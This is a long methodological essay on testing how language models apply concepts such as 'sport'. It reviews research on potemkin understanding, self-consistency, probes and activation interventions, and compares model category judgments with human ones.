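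The new activities should include some that are unlike the original twenty. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) used simple rules about strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To create unfamiliar cases, they altered the strings in 15 ways, for example by misspelling a word, translating it or changing its capitalization. After further training on unaltered strings, GPT-3 classified every unaltered test string correctly for ten of the 29 rules.

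They then trained GPT-3 on every kind of alteration except one and tested it on that one. GPT-3 scored above 90 per cent on all ten rules when the omitted alteration was an inserted instruction, on six when it was extra spaces, and on only three when it was formatting marks. A description that predicts every answer about familiar activities could fail in the same way on invented games or contests between machines.

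### Comparing the answers with the stated definition

The researcher can next ask the model, in a fresh conversation, what makes something a sport. If it defines a sport as a strenuous contest but accepts darts, its definition doesn't describe its applied concept. She can then have other people apply the definition to her list, or have the model apply it with a meaningless label in place of "sport", and count how often the results differ from the original answers.

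In 2023, Sherburn and colleagues compared models' classifications with the rules the models stated, using models that are now very old. They showed each model 64 labelled strings, picked the three rules it applied most accurately, and asked it to state each one. An explanation counted as correct if it described the model's own classifications, even if it differed from the intended rule. GPT-3 classified about 90 per cent of the altered strings correctly but gave a correct explanation in only 7 per cent of cases. GPT-4 gave one in 72 per cent.

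Further training did little to improve GPT-3's explanations. Once it had been trained to classify both ordinary and altered strings with over 90 per cent accuracy for ten rules, it gave no correct explanation in 200 attempts. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never stated seven of the ten rules.

Two years later, Mancoridis and colleagues found the reverse. Their seven models gave correct definitions in 94.2 per cent of cases but often misapplied the concepts. These models were better than the earlier ones, but the tests also differed in what a model could have memorised. In the earlier test, a model had to work out a rule from examples, such as one about lizards in a string of words, which no dictionary defines. The newer test used established concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy, whose textbook definitions a model can repeat. "Sport" is also an established concept,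 so a good definition of it is weak evidence of how the model classifies activities.

### Writing and editing examples

Mancoridis and colleagues used 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Their models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of which their developers have since replaced. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task:

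- Classifying: decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generating: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

A correct definition followed by failures of this kind is called *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Russian story. The *potemkin rate* is the share of answers that are wrong when the model has defined the concept correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

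These figures are not directly comparable. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing equal to 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5 per cent of the classifications were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models in fact made fewer mistakes when classifying than when writing or editing.

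The results also differ a lot between subjects. This table shows the percentage of wrong answers in each subject, averaged over the seven models and without the doubling.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In game theory, the models were best at recognising examples and worst at writing them. The extra conditions in the writing tasks are a likely reason. One task asked for a game with nine outcomes, an exact number of them Pareto optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse), and sometimes required that no payoff appear twice. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail by miscounting. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects that subject.

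The sports researcher should therefore keep the extra conditions simple. She could ask the model to describe an invented activity that barely counts as a sport, and then to change one thing so that it no longer does. She can compare these edits with the results of her factorial design, so she doesn't need an answer key. In the invented results, competition had the largest effect on the model's answers and formal rules the smallest. If the model usually turned a sport into a non-sport by removing the formal rules and keeping the competition, its edits and its answers would indicate different concepts.

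### Other explanations for the errors

Some of the classification errors in the Potemkin study may come from a habit of favoring one answer. The researchers asked only whether the example was "a true instance" of the concept, and did not ask the opposite question. For example, suppose a model's judgment is 2 in log-odds for every true example and −2 for every false one. Without a habit, it gets 12 per cent of each wrong. A habit that adds 2 to the log-odds of yes reduces the errors on true examples to 2 per cent but raises those on false examples to 50 per cent. The average error rises from 12 to 26 per cent, although the model's judgments are the same.

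These numbers are invented. The published rates don't show whether this happened because they combine errors on true and false examples, but Mancoridis and colleagues released their data, so someone could check. A tendency to favor yes or no still would not explain why the models wrote bad examples.

Disputed labels are another possible cause. For the psychological biases, the models read posts from an internet forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and decided whether the writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism (assuming that other people's motives are selfish). Three psychologists labelled each case, and the majority label counted as correct, so a model that agreed with the losing side of a 2–1 vote would be marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, got 41 per cent of these cases wrong but only 9 per cent of those in game theory, where the correct answer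 can mostly be calculated.

Disputed labels can't explain all the errors, because the seven models still got an average of 21 per cent wrong in game theory. But the contrast suggests that some of the apparent misunderstanding was disagreement about borderline items. For "sport", which has no answer key, the same comparison would measure only how often the model agrees with the researcher's labellers.

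It is also unclear how well people would do. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline, though it accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The post halves the overall rates to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. This is right for the first rate, which had been doubled, but the other two should have stayed at 0.40, so the post makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

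Mancoridis and colleagues reply to the worry about difficulty by presenting selected mistakes that they say a person who understood the concept would not make. In one striking example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme. But hand-picked examples don't show how common such mistakes are. A better test would be to give the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

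One simulation required more evidence of understanding at the start. A model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before its answers to ten more questions were considered. This improved performance on the ten questions only modestly. The standard was high, since a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of answering ten in a row correctly. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a few correct answers as proof that a model will get the rest right.

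### Asking a model to judge its own examples

A model that disagrees with human labels might have a consistent concept of its own or no stable concept at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether each item it had written was an example of the concept. This test needs no answer key, so it suits "sport" well.

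The *incoherence score* is twice the share of cases in which the judgment contradicts the original intention, so a score of 1 again corresponds to guessing. The average was 0.22, meaning the two conflicted in 11 per cent of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

The researchers conclude that the models both misunderstand concepts and apply them inconsistently. That fits GPT-4o, which contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases. It fits Gemini 2.0 Flash less well, because Gemini contradicted itself in fewer than 5 per cent of cases but got 27 per cent of the human-labelled examples wrong. Gemini seems more likely to have a fairly consistent concept that differs from the labellers'. A model may also find its own examples easier to classify because it chooses clear ones, so in the sports study the researcher could ask for activities that barely count as sports and others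 that just miss.

A second automated test gave a much worse result. After a model correctly answered a question from a general-knowledge benchmark, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had been told to insert a subtle error. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from what the researchers expected, which they double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer that it believes.

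Whether it is a lower bound depends on what counts as misunderstanding. If the model's attempt to insert an error fails, a grade of "correct" is accurate but still counts against the model. A slip in a long calculation counts too, even if the model's concept is correct. In the published example, Claude writes that two people are third cousins if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. This is true, but Claude marks it incorrect when grading. The two answers do conflict, but the cause may be a slip in counting generations rather than a mistaken idea of what a cousin is.

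*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the approach to 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models identified these concepts themselves in questions from five benchmarks. In some tests, a model again had to write an example or a non-example and then judge it. In others, it had to list a concept's attributes, or write a flawed explanation and then say whether the explanation was sound.

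The newer study's score is 1 for perfect agreement between writing and judging, and 0 for chance. For a yes-or-no judgment, this is 1 minus the incoherence score, so the earlier study's 0.22 corresponds to 0.78. In the newer study, agreement averaged 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples, and the average of the two is also 0.78. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and concepts differ, but the scores don't show that newer models are more consistent. GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the 2025 study but came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests, which suggests that consistency depends heavily on the concepts and the questions.

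The difference between examples and non-examples again raises the problem of answering habits. Mistral Large scored 0.64 for examples and −0.44 for non-examples. It accepted 82 per cent of the examples it had written, but also 72 per cent of the non-examples. It may have written non-examples that were really examples, or it may tend to approve whatever it is shown. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. The sports researcher could separate the two by using a wording pair to ask whether each invented activity is a sport.

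A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their scores with a collection of clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for medical knowledge. The comparison included only ten models, and leaving out one of the 12 tests weakened the link considerably. Within a single model, greater consistency about a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Consistent errors are a problem for someone who wants good medical advice, but less so for the sports researcher, who wants to know where the model draws the line, whether or not anyone else would draw it there.

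### Comparing tasks that measure similarity

Psychologists often estimate how people organise concepts by using several tasks and checking whether the results agree. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. In the first task, people listed features of each thing and others checked which features applied. In the second, people decided which of two things was more like another given thing. In the last, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

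The researchers used each task to calculate the distances between the 30 concepts, then measured how well the distances from one task explained the variation in those from another. Distances based on features explained 96 per cent of the variation in those based on comparisons of three things and 84 per cent of the variation in those based on ratings. The comparisons and the ratings shared 72 per cent of their variation. The features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from American online workers, so the agreement held across languages.

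GPT-3's results were less consistent across tasks than people's. Its features and its comparisons shared about 72 per cent of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human tasks, but its ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. A researcher who had used only the ratings would have described GPT-3's concepts quite differently. When some of the tested models reasoned before answering, their results became more like people's, but only some of them became more consistent across tasks.

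All these tasks measure similarity, which doesn't determine where a concept's boundary lies. Even if a model's ratings implied a different distance between chess and football than its comparisons did, its answers to "Is chess a sport?" could still be stable.

More recent work shows that two measures can agree well when the tasks behind them are nearly the same. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) compared two measures on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and fast, in open models that had not been trained as assistants. The first was the probability the model gave "fast" as the next word after "Airplanes are", relative to its most probable word. For the second, the model completed a sentence about what airplanes are known for, and another model judged whether "fast" could be inferred from the completed sentence. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.88. Both rely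 on finishing a sentence, so this comparison is less demanding than the one between GPT-3's features and its ratings.

Mun and colleagues also tested whether the models adjusted their scores for a feature to its context. For example, airplanes with strong engines should be more likely to be fast than airplanes in general. The smallest model's scores rose in such contexts for 82 per cent of the pairs, but those of a much larger model, OLMo 3 32B, rose for 50 per cent, as expected by chance. The researchers suggest that large models memorise the statement without context more strongly.

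The measure may explain part of this. The score compares a feature with the model's most probable word, so it can't rise further once the feature is that word. Larger models may reach this limit more often. About half of the pairs came from the features that the models ranked highest, which makes reaching the limit more likely.

### Reading the concept from the model's activations

The next check uses a probe, which predicts a feature from the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. To train one for "sport", the researcher would record the activations as the model reads descriptions of clear sports and clear non-sports, and find the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups. She would then apply the probe to borderline items such as chess and compare its classifications with the model's answers.

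The choice of training examples matters as much here as it does for questions. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing them, called delineating a concept. The researchers defined four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each, GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In the first text of one pair, someone aims to reach a million followers this year, and in the second, someone needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then labelled all the texts again using the definitions, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two texts received different labels.

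They trained probes on seven open-weight models. A probe for ambition that read the last token in a middle or late layer of Llama 3 8B classified 91 or 92 per cent of new texts correctly. They also checked whether the activations already contained the concept or the probes had learned it themselves. When they shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. When they limited the probes for the same two layers to 80 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096, accuracy was still 80 and 88 per cent.

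Some of this accuracy may come from vocabulary alone. A probe that used only the average of the words' starting representations, before the model had combined them, reached 87 per cent. In these short texts, words like "aim" may be enough to predict the label. The researchers therefore tested the probes on 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared only twice. Probes that averaged over the whole text no longer worked, but the last-token probe's output rose during the relevant sentences and fell afterwards. This is better evidence that the model combines the words into something like the defined concept.

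The labels still depend on the researchers' definition and on how GPT-4o applied it. Students checked samples of several hundred labels for each concept, and the researchers acknowledge that some cases were quite subjective. A probe trained on a different definition of ambition might have done equally well.

Suppose a model represents physical effort and competition separately, each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two researchers with different concepts of sport label the same invented examples.

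| Activity | Effort | Competition | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing race | 1 | 1 | sport | sport |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | sport | not a sport |
| Hiking | 1 | 0 | not a sport | not a sport |
| Reading | 0 | 0 | not a sport | not a sport |

The first researcher's probe can ignore effort and classify an activity as a sport when competition is above 0.5. The second researcher's probe can add competition and effort and classify the activity as a sport when the total is above 1.5. Both probes match their labels perfectly, but neither uses the model's own classification of chess, so their accuracy doesn't show that either researcher has found the model's concept of sport. The model only has to represent competition and effort, because the labels determine how the probe combines them. Shuffling the labels would not reveal the problem, because accuracy would fall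 for both probes.

Leaving chess out of the training examples doesn't solve this, since both probes also fit the other three activities. It would help to compare the probes with the model's answers about many borderline activities, after allowing for its answering habits. If the second probe predicts which of these activities the model accepts and the first doesn't, the second is closer to the model's applied concept.

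The researcher could instead train a probe on the model's own answers. She would then need to check that the probe wasn't just detecting an upcoming "yes", since models have an internal direction for yes and no that is shared across questions. With a wording pair, she can label each case by its verdict rather than by the model's "yes" or "no", so that the label "sport" sometimes goes with "yes" and sometimes with "no".

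### Changing the representation

A probe that predicts the model's answers may rely on information that the model doesn't use to produce them, so the researcher also has to change the representation and check whether the answers change.

Rodriguez and colleagues did this with their questions about invented properties. If birds are daxable, whether a second thing is daxable too should depend on whether it is a kind of bird. They looked for the part of the activations that carries this information, using the following steps:

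1. Ask about a non-member, such as orchids, for which the answer should be "no".
2. Ask about a member, such as robins, and record the activations.
3. Run the question about orchids again, but replace one part of its activations with the same part from the question about robins.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "yes".

The researchers used a training procedure to search for the part that made the answers change as expected. The score is the share of new question pairs for which the answers changed that way. It was between 0.80 and 0.90 in all four models, depending on the model and on how the researchers had measured similarity when choosing the items. In the two models they describe in most detail, intervening worked best in the middle layers, around the end of the second thing's name ("orchids").

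Because such a search might find an effect where none exists, they repeated it with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of the answers "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower, so the method was detecting something specific to the task.

They then tested whether the part they had found represented membership or similarity. They first trained the procedure only on easy cases, in which every member was similar to its category and every non-member was dissimilar. When they tested it on dissimilar members and similar non-members, the score dropped in every model. Either similarity or membership could have separated the training cases, and the procedure had relied more on similarity. A sports study that trained only on football and reading might likewise find a representation of how sport-like an activity is instead of whether the model classifies it as a sport.

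Training on a balanced set of cases reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the researchers chose items using people's odd-one-out judgments, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.85 on a balanced test to 0.63 to 0.67 on the difficult cases. It fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 when they chose items using a measure of similarity based on how words are used in text. The researchers conclude that these models do not separate membership from similarity.

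The fall may have another cause. The expected answers came from the categories in a published dataset, and the models' own answers did not always match them. Llama 3 8B, for example, tended to answer "yes" for similar non-members even when its activations were unaltered. An intervention that perfectly transferred the model's own judgment would sometimes lose points for differing from the dataset, so its score can partly reflect the experimenter's concept as well as the model's.

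For "sport", the researcher should base the expected answers on the model's own classifications. She could transfer activations from rowing, which the model classifies as a sport, to chess, which it doesn't. If those activations encode the classification, the model should now answer "yes" to "Is it true that chess is a sport?" and "no" to "Is it false that chess is a sport?" If it answers "yes" to both, she has probably only made it more inclined to say "yes". She should also check that the answer to an unrelated question, such as whether chess uses a board, stays the same. The strongest evidence would be a change in another task, such as the model now assigning a story about a chess tournament to a newspaper's sports pages.

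## Comparing a model's answers with those of human subjects

A model can sort activities the same way in every task and still classify them as "sport" or not in a way that no person would. To check for this, the researcher has to compare the model's answers with people's. She first needs to know how much people agree with each other, because a model that disagrees with some of them may differ from them no more than they differ among themselves.

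### How much people agree

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 Princeton students decide twice, a month apart, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about typical members, such as a chair for the category furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds.

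*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17 per cent of all answers went against the majority and 12 per cent changed between the sessions. These totals include the clear cases. For borderline items, the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22 per cent of answers changed, and other accounts put the maximum at about 30 per cent.

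Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 students in Leuven, who changed 16 per cent of their answers about fish, sports and tools after a month. This includes switches to or from "unknown", a third option. Skiing, swimming and tennis were the only ones of the 24 possible sports for which every student gave the same answer both times. Huang found that 97.5 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were the same after four weeks. His questions were about moral dilemmas, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's answers can be at least as consistent as a person's.

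Researchers who study typicality ratings measure agreement between people separately from each person's consistency. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, cite figures that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1987. They add their own from 20 students in Sicily, who rated 12 items in each of six categories twice, two weeks apart.

| Measure | Barsalou | Hampton and Passanisi |
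|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the group's average ratings | above 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.96 in five of the six categories |
| Correlation between one person's ratings on two occasions | about 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between two people's ratings | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.37 |

The correlations in the Sicilian study are probably lower because Hampton and Passanisi chose items of moderate typicality, which leaves less variation in typicality for people to agree about. For sports, the correlations were 0.69 within a person and 0.47 between people.

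It may seem odd that the averages are so reliable when individuals agree so little. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.37 and 20 people, the reliability of the average is 7.4/8.03, or about 0.92. Individual differences cancel out in the average, so another group of 20 students would produce nearly the same average. A reliability of 0.92 therefore doesn't show that the students share a concept.

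### An average that nobody holds

People can disagree about whether an item such as chess belongs to a category because they have different thresholds for the same quality or because they look for different qualities. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) tried to separate these two causes by reanalysing 250 students' answers from an earlier study by Verheyen, Hampton and Storms. They used a statistical model that can divide people into groups that rank the items differently. People within a group share a ranking but can have different thresholds.

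For five of the eight categories, dividing the subjects into two or more groups fitted their answers better than treating them as one. For sports, Hampton and Passanisi describe one group that accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80 per cent of the time but hiking only 40 per cent. The other group showed the reverse pattern.

Suppose the groups were the same size and "the reverse" means 40 per cent for chess and 80 per cent for hiking. The average would then be 60 per cent for both activities. A model that accepted each activity 60 per cent of the time would match this average but resemble neither group, since one prefers chess and the other hiking.

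A single person's concept may also change over time. Verheyen and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to their two sessions, which were a month apart. Of the 59 students who changed at least one answer about sports, 14 (24 per cent) moved to the other group, which suggests that they judged the activities by different criteria in the two sessions. Some of these moves could be errors, because the analysis puts each student in the more probable group even when the two probabilities are close.

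Estimates of how many people share a concept also depend on what counts as sharing one. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd puts the chance that two random people have the same concept of a penguin at about 12 per cent. People disagree about whether penguins are heavy, for example, but they can still agree on which animals are penguins. The chance that two people agree on that alone is presumably much higher.

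### One participant, a population or neither

A language model learns from text by many people, so its answers might vary the way a population's do. But each model has a single set of weights, which makes it seem more like one participant. We can't tell from the yes-rate alone whether a model is better compared to a population or to one person.

In this invented example, 60 per cent of the answers accept chess as a sport, and 60 per cent accept darts. The answers could come from any of these sources:

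- Firm people: 60 always accept both games and 40 always reject both.
- Uncertain people: each of 100 people accepts either game with a probability of 0.6, independently each time.
- One model: it accepts either game with a probability of 0.6, and the researcher asks about each game in 100 fresh conversations.

| Expected result (%) | Firm people | Uncertain people | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
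| Accept chess | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Give the same answer about chess when asked again | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| Accept both chess and darts | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Accept only one of them | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Testing people in a second session, or asking them about a second game, distinguishes the firm ones from the uncertain ones. The model's results look like those of the uncertain people, but the method produces this resemblance. Nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so no individual answers about both chess and darts, and the researcher can only pair the answers arbitrarily.

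The model's samples also support a narrower conclusion than the participants' answers do. With 100 answers, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, in all three cases. It indicates how far the result may be from the population's yes-rate when the answers come from people, and from that model's own probability of yes when they come from the model. If she drew 10,000 samples, she could estimate this probability very precisely but would still have only one participant. A significant difference from the human yes-rate would be a finding about this model under this wording, and another model might not show it.

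Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. People disagree because their perceptions, backgrounds and interpretations differ, whereas sampling at a higher temperature only spreads out one model's answers. Inoshita and colleagues use repeated samples to estimate a model's distribution of answers and do not claim that the samples represent different people.

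In the Sicilian study, Hampton and Passanisi removed five students whose ratings matched other students' too closely, with many correlations above 0.95, because they suspected copying. The same rule would exclude twenty runs of a model that gives nearly the same ratings every time.

Asking the model to play 100 invented people, each answering the whole list, would create individual differences that persist across questions. But the results would show what the model predicts such people would say. Using many models avoids this problem, but their training text overlaps, so they are not independent in the way that randomly chosen people are.

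It is often more useful to compare the model with individual participants. If people's ratings correlate with each other at 0.37 on average, a typical person's ratings should correlate with the average of a large group at about √0.37, or 0.61. A model whose ratings correlate with the group average at 0.6 is therefore about as close to it as a typical participant, while a model at 0.9 is closer than almost anyone. The model at 0.9 would predict the group's average well, but its high correlation would also be evidence that it does not answer like one member of the group.

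The researcher can make a similar comparison with yes-or-no answers by calculating how often the model agrees with each participant and how often the participants agree with each other. If the two figures are similar, the model could pass for another participant, at least on this list. She should also check whether it ranks chess above hiking, because a model could agree with everyone about football and tennis and still fit neither of the groups that Verheyen and Storms found.

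### Matching the conditions

The comparison is fair only if people and the model do comparable tasks. This table describes the procedures in the studies above and ways to make a model's task more like them.

| Condition | Human studies | Usual model test | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | a short explanation of the task in the students' own language | a one-line question, often in English | the same text in the same language |
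| Practice | sample ratings for a category outside the test, such as furniture | none | the same sample ratings |
| Context | a page of 24 items, in different orders | one item in each conversation | the whole list in one conversation, in different orders |
| Answer format | 1 or 0 in one study; yes, no or unknown in another | yes or no | the same options |
| Exclusions | inattentive or copying participants | refusals and unreadable replies | rules fixed in advance for both |

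If the model answers the whole list in one conversation, its earlier answers can change its later ones, so a fresh conversation for each item is better for measuring its concept. But students who fill in a page of 24 items can also look back at their answers, so fresh conversations give the model a different task from theirs. The researcher could recruit new participants and ask each of them about a single activity, but she would need hundreds of people. It is easier to test the model both ways, with the whole list in one conversation and with each item in its own. If it gives the same answer about chess both ways, the difference in context probably doesn't explain its disagreement with people about chess.

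Excluding participants can make people look more alike than they are. Hampton and Passanisi dropped two of the 27 students who completed both sessions because their ratings correlated below 0.2 with the rest of the group's on more than four of the 12 tests of one task. This rule is a sensible way to catch people who weren't paying attention, but it could also remove an attentive person with an unusual concept. A model with the same unusual concept would stay in the study and appear to differ from everyone. Putting the five suspected copiers back raised the correlation between people only from 0.37 to 0.39, so the human figures are robust to at least that exclusion.

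She should also say which people she is comparing the model with. The 60 participants in the study by Verheyen and colleagues were first-year psychology students aged 17 to 20, and only five were men. A model whose answers differ from theirs might still match the answers of retired Belgians or of students in Chicago.

### Performance and competence

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. The same distinction applies to concepts. A person might reject squash as a sport because she was thinking of the vegetable, and a model might reject darts because it tends to answer "no". Either could answer differently from someone who has the same concept of a sport.

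If a researcher had recorded only the opening words of the replies to negative questions in the study by Huang and colleagues, she would have concluded that the models judged the acts very differently from people. Most of that difference would have come from how she interpreted "yes".

Giving people and models the same procedure can place unequal demands on them. A student who sees "Sports" above a list of 24 activities knows from experience with questionnaires to use the everyday meaning and answer every item. A model given the same page might explain its answers, skip items or use the Olympic committee's definition of a sport. In a longer test, the student would be at a disadvantage, because a thousand questions in a row would tire her. Making the demands equal can therefore require giving people and models different instructions.

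This reply is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse any failure. A researcher who keeps changing the prompt until the model agrees with people will probably succeed eventually, but the final prompt may have taught the model the answers. She can guard against this by using help that contains no information about sports, giving people the same help, and checking how it affects answers on clear cases.

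In an invented example, three practice questions about furniture raise the model's agreement with the human majority on clear sports and non-sports from 85 to 99 per cent, while people's own agreement rises from 98 to 99. The model's earlier errors probably came from the task rather than its concept of sport. If the model still rejects darts after the practice, and most people accept darts, the researcher has better evidence that its concept differs from theirs.

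A model's answer about a disputed activity is a performance error only if it departs from the model's own applied concept. Most people answering differently doesn't establish that, so a researcher has to measure the model's concept before she can call the answer an error.

### The keystone argument

A keystone set is a short test that people can pass only if they have the correct interpretation of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such a test may be invalid for models. They write F_h for the set of interpretations that people might hold and F_l for the set that models might hold. They show formally that a keystone set for people is also a valid test for models if F_l = F_h.

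This invented example uses a supplied definition, "a contest with agreed rules", so that there is a correct interpretation. Suppose people make only two mistakes in applying it and models make two different ones.

| Interpretation | Chess | Hiking | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: all contests with agreed rules | yes | no | yes |
| Human mistake: only strenuous contests | no | no | yes |
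| Human mistake: strenuous pastimes as well | yes | yes | yes |
| Model mistake: only ball games | no | no | yes |
| Model mistake: only contests with names under ten letters | yes | no | no |

Chess and hiking form a keystone set for people, because anyone who has the concept wrong misclassifies one of the two. Asking people about basketball is unnecessary, since they all classify it correctly. But a model that classifies by the length of the name gets chess and hiking right and basketball wrong.

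The example also shows that the formal condition is stricter than necessary. If models' one mistake were "only ball games", F_l would differ from F_h, but a model that made this mistake would still get the question about chess wrong. The test is valid for models as long as none of their wrong interpretations passes it. The paper's abstract claims that tests designed for people are valid for models *only* if models' misunderstandings mirror human ones. That doesn't follow from the formal result, but someone who knows nothing about how models misunderstand a concept still has no reason to trust the test.

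How much this limits comparisons with people depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If a model and a group of students classify the same 24 activities, she can report how often they agree without assuming anything about F_l. If the activities are a random sample from a larger catalogue, she can also estimate how often they would agree on the rest. The keystone argument applies when she picks a few revealing questions and concludes from the answers that the model shares the human concept.

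The argument also fits "sport" less well than it fits game theory or haiku, because it assumes that there is a correct interpretation and that each person holds one interpretation at a time. Both assumptions are questionable for "sport", since students disagree about the category and change their minds within a month. The study did not test any people, so it also had to assume that they have few misunderstandings.

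Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. The Sicilian study gives some reason to doubt this for everyday categories. Besides rating items, the students rated how important various features were for deciding membership. If people classify by the features they consider important, two students who agree about the features should also rate the items similarly. Hampton and Passanisi measured how similar each pair of students was on each task. These two similarities correlated at only 0.07 within a category, no higher than the 0.09 between unrelated categories.

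Two later studies did find the expected link under certain conditions. The earlier result concerns small differences between people who all know roughly what a sport is, so it doesn't show that someone who can define a haiku might fail to recognise one. But it means that a mismatch between a model's stated criteria for sports and its classifications is not by itself a sign that the model is unlike people.

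Psychologists fill their lists with activities that people disagree about, because these reveal the most about people. If a model misunderstands "sport" in a way that no person does, the mistake may appear in a case nobody would think to ask about. For the sports study, the researcher should therefore add some activities with unusual names, descriptions or settings that every participant still classifies the same way.

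### Three comparisons with human data

This section discusses three recent studies that measured several kinds of agreement between models and people: *From Tokens to Thoughts*, *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025), and the study of emotion labels by Inoshita and colleagues.

| Study | Human data | Model data | Kind of agreement |
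|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tokens to Thoughts* | categories and typicality ratings from the 1970s | internal representations in more than 40 models | how items group together; order of typicality |
| Gupta and colleagues | examples that people listed in five languages | typicality ratings by GPT-4o-mini | order of typicality |
| Inoshita and colleagues | emotion labels from several people for each text | 40 replies per text from each of four models | spread of labels; amount of uncertainty |

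*From Tokens to Thoughts* compares human categories with models' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The researchers took 1,049 items from the classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and had an algorithm sort each model's embeddings of them into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings of words on their own and peaked at about 0.55 for embeddings that took context into account. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or outscored models a hundred times its size.

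The match with typicality was much weaker, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. The researchers conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss finer distinctions within them. The evidence for boundaries is indirect, because the algorithm has to put every item in some cluster. Even if a model doesn't count chess as a sport, the algorithm could group it with the sports because it is even less like furniture or vegetables. The typicality figures come from the embeddings of words on their own, so they may be weak evidence of how the models would rate the items if asked.

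Other ways of measuring typicality have given higher correlations. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, measured the probability that early models such as GPT-2 assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for other items. These probabilities correlated with human ratings from 1975 at between 0.24 and 0.41. A program based only on counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did nearly as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the agreement may not reflect anything like a concept.

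*From Tokens to Thoughts* describes the classic datasets as previously unavailable in machine-readable form, which would make it less likely that the models had learned them. But four years earlier, Misra and colleagues had already used 565 of the ratings from 1975. In any case, learning the ratings should have raised the correlations with typicality, so it can't explain why those correlations were so low.

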